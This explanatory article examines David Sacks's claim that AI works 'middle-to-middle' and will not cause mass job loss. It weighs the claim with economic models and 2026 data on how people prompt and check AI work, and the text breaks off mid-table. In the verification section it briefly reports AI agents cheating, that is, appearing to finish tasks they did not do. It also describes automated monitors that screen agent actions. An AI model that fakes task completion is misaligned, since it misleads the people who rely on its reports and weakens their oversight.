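# David Sacks's claim that AI works "middle-to-middle" and will not cause mass job loss

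## What Sacks said and where the phrase came from

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "czar" for artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, argued that the story of mass job loss from AI was overhyped. He said that AI models do the middle part of a task, while people still have to tell the models what to do and check the results. Borrowing a phrase from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, he described AI as working "middle-to-middle", not "end-to-end". The phrase combines a claim about technology, that AI still needs a person at both ends of a task, with a claim about employment, that this need will protect the number of jobs. The claim about technology could be true even if the claim about employment is false, for instance if one person can direct and check work that used to occupy five.

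Prompting means telling an AI system what to do and giving it the context it needs. Verifying means checking that its output is correct and fit for use. A lawyer prompts a model when she asks it to draft a contract, and verifies its work when she reads the draft for errors. An end-to-end AI would do everything from setting the goal to confirming the result without her. An agent is a system that takes many steps toward a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so a person has to step in less often. Economists call it augmentation when AI lets workers produce more and they keep their jobs, and displacement when AI reduces the number of people employed in a kind of work. The same model could augment the law firm's staff if the firm takes on more contracts, or displace workers if the number of contracts stays fixed and the firm stops hiring juniors.

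### Amodei's warning and the first reply

Sacks invests in technology through his firm, Craft Ventures, and co-hosts All-In, a podcast about technology, business and politics. When Donald Trump named him to the new czar post in December 2024, Fortune (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley.

The argument about jobs took shape in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also warned that unemployment could reach 20%. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* quotes the reason Amodei gave CNN, that the models are "very much at the center" of what an entry-level worker would do. Like Srinivasan, Amodei put AI in the middle of the work, but he thought the middle was most of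 a junior employee's job.

Srinivasan, an angel investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, published his phrase on X in June 2025, in an eight-point post that Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* reprints. In the first point, he called prompting and verifying the new bottleneck, since AI "does tasks middle-to-middle, not end-to-end", and predicted that business spending would move toward those two steps. He made no forecast about employment there. In two later points about jobs, he wrote that AI lets a person do any job passably, though the work often needs a specialist for polish, and that AI takes the job of the previous AI, as GPT-4 did to GPT-3. He ended by cautioning that his points might no longer hold once "self-prompting, self-verifying, and self-replicating AI" took off in the physical world. He left it unclear whether software that prompts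 and checks itself would be enough to invalidate them, or whether robots would be needed too.

Sacks responded to the 20% figure that same month, at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington. He said it was "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of one, and he did not expect 20% unemployment. He granted that students and workers would need some retraining. Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'* reports that he expected agents to work under the guidance of people who know how to use them, and that he warned workers they would lose their jobs to someone who "knows how to do AI better". So he already accepted that individuals could lose out, but he denied that this would lead to mass unemployment.

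### The two posts of August 2025

Over the weekend of August 2–3, 2025, Sacks combined this argument with Srinivasan's phrase in a post on X, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog embedded in its report. He called the job-loss narrative overhyped and wrote that AI models "still need to be prompted and verified, often iteratively, to drive business value". He credited Srinivasan for "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end", and described the human part as supervision. Srinivasan's June original drew a conclusion about spending, whereas Sacks drew one about jobs and left out the caveat about self-prompting AI. Some of these differences are due to the brevity of a social media post.

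A much longer statement followed the next weekend. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote, using a mocking name for people who expect disaster from AI. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, most of the statement dealt with the structure of the industry. Sacks argued that leading models performed about equally well, that open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that specialised applications had room to grow. He turned last to human oversight, writing that models need context and heavy prompting, that somebody must verify the output, and that the cycle has to repeat before it yields much business value. He said models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He called apocalyptic job forecasts "as overhyped as AGI itself", referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that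 could match people across most intellectual work.

Lichtenberg's article says that Srinivasan described AGI as middle-to-middle, but Srinivasan wrote "AI". The error matters because AGI, which could match people across most intellectual work, could presumably do much of the prompting and checking too.

### The Microsoft list in the news that week

Sacks's first August post came amid headlines about a Microsoft list of 40 occupations. ForkLog presented them as jobs that AI could replace, although the research behind the list did not measure that. ForkLog also named translators, proofreaders and entry-level lawyers among the professions likely to disappear or change greatly.

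Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed about 200,000 anonymised conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a set of 332 work activities from O\*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It did this twice, once for what the user was trying to accomplish and once for what the AI did in response. The researchers then gave every occupation an "AI applicability score". They kept the activities that made up at least 0.05% of use, and for each of these they multiplied three quantities:

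score = sum of (completion rate × scope share × importance to the occupation)

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a second classifier judged that the AI finished the task. The scope share is the proportion of conversations in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The published score averages the results for user goals and AI actions.

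A high score therefore means that people bring a chatbot the sort of tasks an occupation contains, and that the chatbot often helps. Whether an employer then wants fewer people depends on factors the data don't cover. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), that it "would be a mistake" to infer job or wage loss from a high overlap, because they had no data on what businesses do with the technology. Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* repeats the point and adds that O\*NET's task lists miss much of the judgment a job requires, and that the researchers could hardly tell work conversations from leisure ones.

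The study offers limited support for Sacks's claim. Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI could assist users with a broader part of their work than it could perform directly, which fits his view of AI as a tool that people use. But every conversation in the sample was with a chatbot, which is built to respond to a person's requests, so the data cannot show whether AI needs a person to start it.

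### Where he said it aloud

The documented source of the claim is the X post, though accounts often place it on All-In. Video Highlight's *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom’s 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*, a machine-made summary of an August 2025 episode, describes a discussion of how models need detailed prompts and validation but does not include the phrase.

Sacks did say "middle to middle" on a different podcast, run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm posted the interview on November 3, 2025, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), and the episode notes in a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation* list a chapter called "Polytheistic AI and 'End-to-End' Humans". In the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks credits Srinivasan and says that AI is middle to middle "whereas humans are end to end".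 This differs slightly from the August version, in which people did the two ends of the task and AI did the rest. In the a16z version, only people can carry a task the whole way through, and AI helps along part of it.

He also explained his view at more length than he had on X. He said an agent told simply to sell a product was very unlikely to work out what that meant, but a sales representative could give it a specific task and get much better results. He then turned to "the whole job loss narrative" and said he did not think AI would wipe out human jobs. He limited that forecast, saying it held "at least for the foreseeable future" and that he doubted anyone could predict what would happen beyond five or ten years. StationLM's transcript comes from a July 2026 replay, so a listener could easily mistake these remarks for newer ones.

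### From denial to a forecast of job gains

In January 2026, on All-In's annual prediction show, Sacks went beyond doubting a giant wave of unemployment and forecast that AI would lead to job gains. That same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the pessimism about AI in the United States a "self-inflicted injury". Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reported that his main concern there was that pessimism would lead to too much regulation.

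He left the czar post two months later. Reuters reported on March 26, 2026, that Sacks was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out. Mitchell (2026) explained in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that the law caps such service at 130 days, which Sacks had not served consecutively. He kept an advisory role by becoming co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Srinivasan was still making his half of the argument in April, in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), whose theme is that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to check.

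Sacks's fullest recent defence came in a debate with his co-host Jason Calacanis on the May 29, 2026 episode of All-In, *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). The debate began with a daily briefing that the show's producer had set up using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sacks admired the long, technical instructions behind it and took them as proof that a company cannot simply drop AI into its operations and expect results. The producer then said that Claude had written the instructions itself from a general request. Sacks joked that he had overrated the producer, but maintained that someone still has to "supervise, iterate, validate". A person had started the work and was still improving it, but the exchange supports Sacks less than he allowed, because Claude had done much of what he took for skilled prompting.

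Calacanis pointed to layoffs at Meta, Block and Cloudflare and predicted massive job displacement. Sacks replied that these were anecdotes, that some of the companies had hired too many people, and that nobody was weighing the losses against new jobs. He cited low overall unemployment and rising job postings for software developers. He accepted that AI now writes most code, but argued that people are needed to manage all the new code. Like Sacks, Calacanis expected the economy to grow on balance, with start-ups hiring much of the talent, but he thought the transition would be extremely painful for drivers and warehouse workers. Sacks asked where he could collect his apology, then conceded that everyone should probably be humble about the future.

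By September he was saying "this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He was referring to fears that AI could harm people, a broader subject than employment.

### The dispute over motives

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus say that Sacks dismisses valid worries, and others criticize him for his investments. A technology investor has an interest in rapid adoption and light regulation. Lichtenberg noted that Craft Ventures moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when Sacks began advising the White House. That removes two direct conflicts, but a venture capitalist still has reason to care how the industry fares. Sacks also had a political interest when he dismissed the 20% figure in June 2025. Struyk reported that Trump was then trying to pass a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing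 their own AI laws for ten years. A forecast of mass unemployment would have made that bill harder to defend.

Sacks in turn accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to favour one's own company over its rivals. In the a16z interview he pointed to a speech by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Sacks, a lawyer in the audience reported that Clark admitted in the question-and-answer session that transparency laws were a stepping stone to government approval of new models before release, and that frightening people was part of the strategy. Sacks argued that big companies can wait for approvals but start-ups cannot. He said Anthropic had denied the accusation. His evidence is second-hand and concerns the licensing of models, so it does not show that Amodei's employment forecast was insincere.

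In the May episode, Sacks said that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had walked back their warnings about jobs, which he took as vindication. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya said the AI companies had become optimistic about employment because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. If self-interest can explain both the warnings and the retreat from them, it is a poor guide to which forecast was right.

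## How the argument gets from human checking to safe jobs

Sacks made his case in posts and interviews and never set it out formally, but it has four steps:

1. AI does the middle of a task.
2. People still have to prompt it and verify the result.
3. AI therefore replaces pieces of jobs and not whole jobs.
4. There will therefore be no mass job loss.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that AI does only part of each job to the claim that most jobs will remain. If AI takes over three-quarters of the work in each of four jobs, an employer can combine what remains into one job and let three people go, even though AI does none of the four jobs from start to finish. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) classes this as automation, in which AI does most of the tasks because it is cheaper and people handle exceptions, validation or supervision.

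### Srinivasan's reasons for putting people at both ends

Srinivasan defended the first two steps in an essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, which develops his June 2025 post. He argued that current agents cannot set complex goals or properly verify outputs, so users must put a lot of effort into prompting, checking and connecting systems. He also argued that AI relies on people to notice what is happening around them and type it in.

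His forecast that business spending would move to the two ends is about how a budget is divided, not how large it is. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours at $100 an hour, including two hours specifying and checking the work. If AI cuts the total to two and a half hours, all spent specifying and checking, those tasks rise from 20% of the labour bill to 100%, while the bill falls from $1,000 to $250.

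Checking also takes more work for some products than for others. Srinivasan pointed out that people can judge an image or a user interface by eye, whereas long stretches of AI-written text or code are hard to verify. By his reasoning, programmers and lawyers should keep more of their working hours than illustrators.

As in his June post, he allowed that these limits might not last, for example if someone combined the probabilistic style of AI models with the strict logic of conventional software, which he called an open research problem. An employment forecast based on these limits would lose its basis if they were overcome.

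### A worked example

Even if the limits last, they do not determine the number of workers. The same ten-hour contract takes one hour to specify, eight to draft and one to check. AI removes the eight hours of drafting but adds half an hour of checking, which leaves 2.5 human hours, a quarter of the original total. If the price falls in line with labour hours, it also drops to a quarter of what it was.

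The effect on employment then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity has a constant value e, the quantity bought changes by the factor 0.25^(−e). Each contract needs 0.25 times as much labour as before, so the labour needed changes by this factor:

0.25 × 0.25^(−e) = 0.25^(1−e)

For an industry of 100 lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, the results are:

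| | Contracts a week | Human hours a week | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 4,000 | 100 |
| With AI, e = 0.5 | 800 | 2,000 | 50 |
| With AI, e = 1 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 100 |
| With AI, e = 1.5 | 3,200 | 8,000 | 200 |

A person specifies and checks every contract in every row, so having people at both ends of the work does not determine whether the industry employs 50 lawyers or 200.

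If clients bought no more contracts than before, the industry would still need 25 lawyers for the human steps, however fast the drafting became. The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Amodei himself cited it in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), when he discussed what happens once AI automates most of a job. But even with 25 lawyers still needed, the other three-quarters could lose their jobs.

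The example assumes that clients receive the whole saving. If firms keep part of it as profit, or spend it on AI, the price falls less and attracts fewer buyers. If the price falls by only half, employment holds steady at an elasticity of 2 instead of 1. The example also assumes a very large saving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15–30%, though they predate current agents. A 25% gain would leave about 89 of the 100 lawyers at an elasticity of 0.5, and raise the number to about 112 at an elasticity of 1.5.

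### Cheaper work and the Jevons paradox

On All-In's prediction show in January 2026, Sacks added a claim about demand based on the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Britain, for example, burned more coal as steam engines improved. In a clip from the show, Sacks says that when a resource gets cheaper, "the aggregate demand for it actually increases" because people discover new uses. He expected this to happen with computer code, and said the number of radiologists was rising because people wanted more scans. According to Video Highlight's *All-In's 2026 Predictions*, the discussion also covered the need for doctors to interpret the scans and check what AI finds.

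Sacks needs a stronger premise than the one he stated, because demand for contracts increases in every row of the table, including the one where half the lawyers lose their jobs. Employment grows only if the number of contracts bought rises by a larger factor than labour per contract falls. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox applies to labour only if buyers respond strongly to lower prices and human skills are a necessary complement to the tasks that AI automates. If the middle-to-middle claim is true, it meets the condition about human skills but leaves open how strongly buyers will respond.

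Automation has both added and cut jobs, sometimes in the same industry. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Automation at first added jobs in these industries because demand was highly elastic. Later, when consumers had most of what they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment. People who own one set of clothes will buy more when cloth gets cheaper, but they may not once their wardrobes are full. An occupation could therefore gain jobs from AI for years and then start to lose them. Bessen concluded that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could well force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

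Software is a promising case for Sacks. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheap development makes it worthwhile to write programs for one person or a temporary need, but leaves open whether demand will grow enough to outweigh the fall in costs. Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which sells document-management software to businesses, expects the number of software engineers to rise. In Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*, he says that a problem that once took 30 or 50 engineers may now take 5 or 10, so drug makers, banks and manufacturers can afford projects they could never justify before. If a project shrinks from 50 engineers to 10, companies would need five times as many projects to employ the same number of engineers.

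Levie thinks much of the new demand will be for work nobody does today. One of his essays, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, gives the example of contracts that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. Levie told Platformer that he had asked an AI agent to list companies he could visit on a trip, then spent two hours emailing the people it found. This worked so well that he wondered whether to give the task to a full-time employee.

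Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the same pattern in legal, consulting and financial services. Fortune (2026) cautioned that the paradox works when a cheaper input creates new demand. That may be true of financial advice, which many people cannot afford now, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

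If demand for a product grows too slowly to keep all its workers employed, those who lose their jobs may still find work elsewhere. David George, a general partner at a16z, makes this case for the whole economy in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). He accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does leaves less for people. He argues that human wants have no fixed limit. Farming accounted for about a third of US employment in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, and workers moved into factories, shops, hospitals and offices. According to Quartz, Sacks drew on the same history in June 2025, telling his audience that past revolutions had reduced the number of farmers without raising long-term unemployment.

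In the worked example, at an elasticity of 0.5, clients spend half as much on contracts as before. They can spend the money they save on something else, which creates work for other people.

George's examples include some severe losses within occupations. US travel agencies employ about half as many people as they did around 2000, although their workers' average weekly earnings have risen from 87% of the overall average to 99%. He denies that spreadsheets doomed bookkeepers, but he reports a loss of about 1 million bookkeepers alongside a gain of about 1.5 million financial analysts. The combined total grew, but a bookkeeper could not necessarily become an analyst. In a footnote, George concedes that demand for some goods reaches a limit, since few households want a third car, but he considers it absurd to think that demand for cognition has reached its limit.

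The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also doesn't expect permanent mass unemployment, but she does expect firms to manage with fewer people. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she considers a firm that needs 20 workers instead of 200. She expects the vast majority of the other 180 to find new jobs, and notes that the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. Her reasoning supports Sacks's conclusion better than his own does, because it can hold even if people don't keep the two ends of their old jobs, as long as there is other work that employers would still rather give to people than to AI.

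Some pessimists accept that the amount of work is not fixed. Saanya Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that Amodei accepts this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* but still fears that many people will struggle to find an economic role. He has also cautioned that AI is moving faster than past technologies, so new jobs may come too late for some of the people who lose old ones. The economist Anton Korinek makes a more basic objection, that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’*). Machines could then do both the new work and the old, so unlimited wants would not guarantee anyone a job.

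### The last mile and the O-ring model

Levie also argues that the human part of a job is worth more than its share of the hours. He says that when AI produces a program or a contract, it has done the first 80% of the job, and the remaining 20% is "all the value creation of that profession". For an engineer, that 20% includes keeping the software running and waking up to deal with a security breach. He adds that customers ask for more once they know what is possible, so the 90% of a job that AI has automated soon becomes only 50% of a bigger job. In the worked example, clients would want more complicated contracts, and each would take more than 2.5 human hours.

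Economists describe a similar effect with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of each step in production to get the quality of the finished product, so one failed step ruins the whole.

Suppose a person does one step of making a product, AI does the other, and the product's quality is the quality of the two steps multiplied together. If the person improves her step from 0.8 to 0.9, the product improves by 0.05 when the AI's step has a quality of 0.5, but by 0.1 when the AI's step is perfect, so better AI doubles the value of her improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor making this point about automation in general, that it raises "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

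In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) developed the idea for a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she spends the time on the others and does them better. Her income can rise as long as automation is only partial. They concluded that indices that add up the exposure of separate tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another. In the example, the lawyer could spend her free hours negotiating better terms instead of taking on more contracts. If clients will pay for the improvement, her firm doesn't have to cut any jobs.

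But workers can become more valuable while their numbers fall. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) explains Autor and Thompson's 2025 argument that automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises wages but lowers employment, while automating its expert tasks does the reverse. Levie says the expertise lies in the last 20% of a job. If he is right, their theory predicts that professionals will be better paid but fewer, as happened with travel agents. Srinivasan's remark that AI lets a person do any job passably fits the opposite case, in which more people can enter an occupation but earn less.

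Juniors may bear most of the loss. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, found that keeping tasks bundled can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy approaching full automation, in which the number of jobs that people hold and their total income shrink at the same rate. Average income per remaining job can therefore hold up, or even rise, when hardly any of those jobs are left.

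A human step is also not safe just because people do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. In the model, the cheapest arrangement may give AI a step at which people have the advantage, because that step is part of a chain. Existing patterns of automation fit the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. For instance, a lawyer might be better than AI at checking an intermediate draft, but her firm may still prefer to have her read only the final one.

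### Losing a job to someone who uses AI better

Sacks says that workers will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better, not to AI itself. That can be true whether or not the total number of jobs falls. If one AI user replaces one colleague, the number of jobs stays the same. But in the worked example, one lawyer with AI can do the work of four. If clients buy no more contracts than before, each lawyer who stays takes over the work of three others. Those three lose their jobs to a better user of AI, as Sacks warned, and employment falls by 75%.

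The saying is sound advice for one worker, since skill with AI improves her chances against her colleagues, but following it cannot protect all workers at once. If all 100 lawyers learn to use AI equally well, the industry still needs only 50 of them at an elasticity of 0.5.

It also leaves out people who are never hired. Edwards told Platformer that when a chatbot makes existing staff more productive, an employer can grow the business without adding staff. A graduate the firm would otherwise have hired then misses out, even if she uses AI better than anyone who works there.

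## Whether people still have to prompt and verify

As of late 2026, people still start most of the work that AI does and are responsible for the results. But a single instruction now leads AI to do far more work than it did in August 2025, when Sacks made his claim, and some organisations have automated much of the checking. Most of the measurements come from software companies and AI laboratories, which adopted agents early, so the data probably show more automation than there is in a typical office.

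### Starting the work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff give them. Between March and October, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

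"Unaided" means that nobody stepped in after handing over the task. A person had already chosen the task, described it and decided to give it to an agent. The other 54% includes tasks that an agent finished with some help. The percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that the researchers may have changed what they assign, so part of the rise could come from better choices of task.

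Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is a form of checking, so agents did well at a job that, according to Sacks, people still have to do.

People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents write. That small fraction is weak evidence by itself, because a decision may take one sentence to write while the resulting code takes thousands of lines.

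Staff interviews also suggest that people are still needed, though it is uncertain how long this will last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

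*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though Claude also supplied some of the ratings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that none of the work was fully autonomous.

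A task that Claude leads still fits Srinivasan's description, because a person starts and supervises it. But prompting takes up a smaller share of the effort as tasks get longer. If describing a task takes ten minutes, that is a third of a half-hour job but about 4% of a four-hour one. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who hand over at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once each week. About a quarter use "skills", which are saved instructions for complex workflows that they can share, so one person's prompt can serve many colleagues.

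Agents do some of the prompting too. OpenAI's count of the agents a researcher has running includes subagents that other agents started. Srinivasan warned that his points might no longer apply once self-prompting AI took off in the physical world. A limited form of self-prompting is already routine within software.

OpenAI also asked 101 staff members what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. The trade was hypothetical, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it. Still, people who prompt agents for a living valued them this highly.

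### Where checking holds work back

Srinivasan called verification a bottleneck, and some of the companies that use AI most have found the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With a 180% increase, there is more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Time spent checking code and deciding what to build may explain part of the gap, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

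*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) observed the checking directly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also made comparisons with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

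The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, although in their main estimate the researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of developers who reviewed other people's changes grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Work moved toward the human end of the process, as Srinivasan predicted.

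AI's errors are one reason people still have to check its work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on regular tasks at their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to staff. The best models scored 65% on average, so someone has to find and supply what is missing before the work is usable.

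AI agents also sometimes cheat, meaning they appear to complete a task without doing it. Across 25 test scenarios in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security start-up Gray Swan (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates in ordinary work may differ.

Checking is still necessary when the cheating rate is low, but each check is less likely to find anything. At a rate of 0.8%, a reviewer who can't tell in advance which results involve cheating would have to examine 125 on average to find one that does. If each review costs $30, that is $3,750 per cheat found, compared with about $48 at a rate of 62.8%. Employers therefore have less reason to pay for checks as models improve, even though some errors remain.

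One result in mathematics is an almost literal case of middle-to-middle work. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought this combination for decades. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

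Three experts were still involved, as Sacks would expect. But the middle of this task was the discovery itself, the part researchers usually get credit for. Levie's claim that people keep the most valuable 20% of a job doesn't fit this case well.

The checking mattered, though. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

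### When people check less or machines take over

When review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and most of the added human reviews were approvals without comment.

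Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers who made AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and can miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. The company offered its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see. The company kept shipping roughly twice as much per developer while people looked at a smaller share of the work.

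Volunteers who write open-source software show a similar tendency. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for work without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for changes that did show signs of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

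Anthropic relies mostly on automated systems to watch for dangerous behaviour by its agents. IT之家 reports that one system checks actions before agents carry them out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These systems look for harmful actions and do not judge whether the work is good, but they show that a very large process can run with only a few people doing the final checks.

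Medicine has stricter rules, and a regulator there has planned in advance how human checking will decrease. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). From then on, the physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

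A person remains at the end of the process at every stage, so the pilot is always middle-to-middle in a loose sense. But the physician's time per patient falls sharply. If the number of patients doubles and the weekly sample stays the same size, the physician's workload doesn't change.

A machine can check some software with more certainty than a person could. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A conventional program checks that each logical step in a proof follows from the last and rejects any that doesn't, so nobody has to trust Claude or read the proof.

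This kind of work used to take a lot of expert labor; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before completing the proofs. Its work is close to the combination of probabilistic AI and strict logic that Srinivasan had described as an open research problem.

People still have to decide what to prove. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want. A contract or a marketing plan is even harder to verify with a proof, because nobody can write down in logical form everything that would make it good.

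### Why firms may skip the check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task with AI and the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. The model therefore predicts a widening "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

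Suppose agents can do 1,000 tasks a week and a firm's experts can check 200 of them. If the agents improve to 2,000 tasks and the experts to 250, the experts check more work than before, but the share they can check falls from 20% to 12.5%. The firm can leave the other 1,750 tasks undone or accept the results unchecked.

The model sorts work into four zones according to the two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
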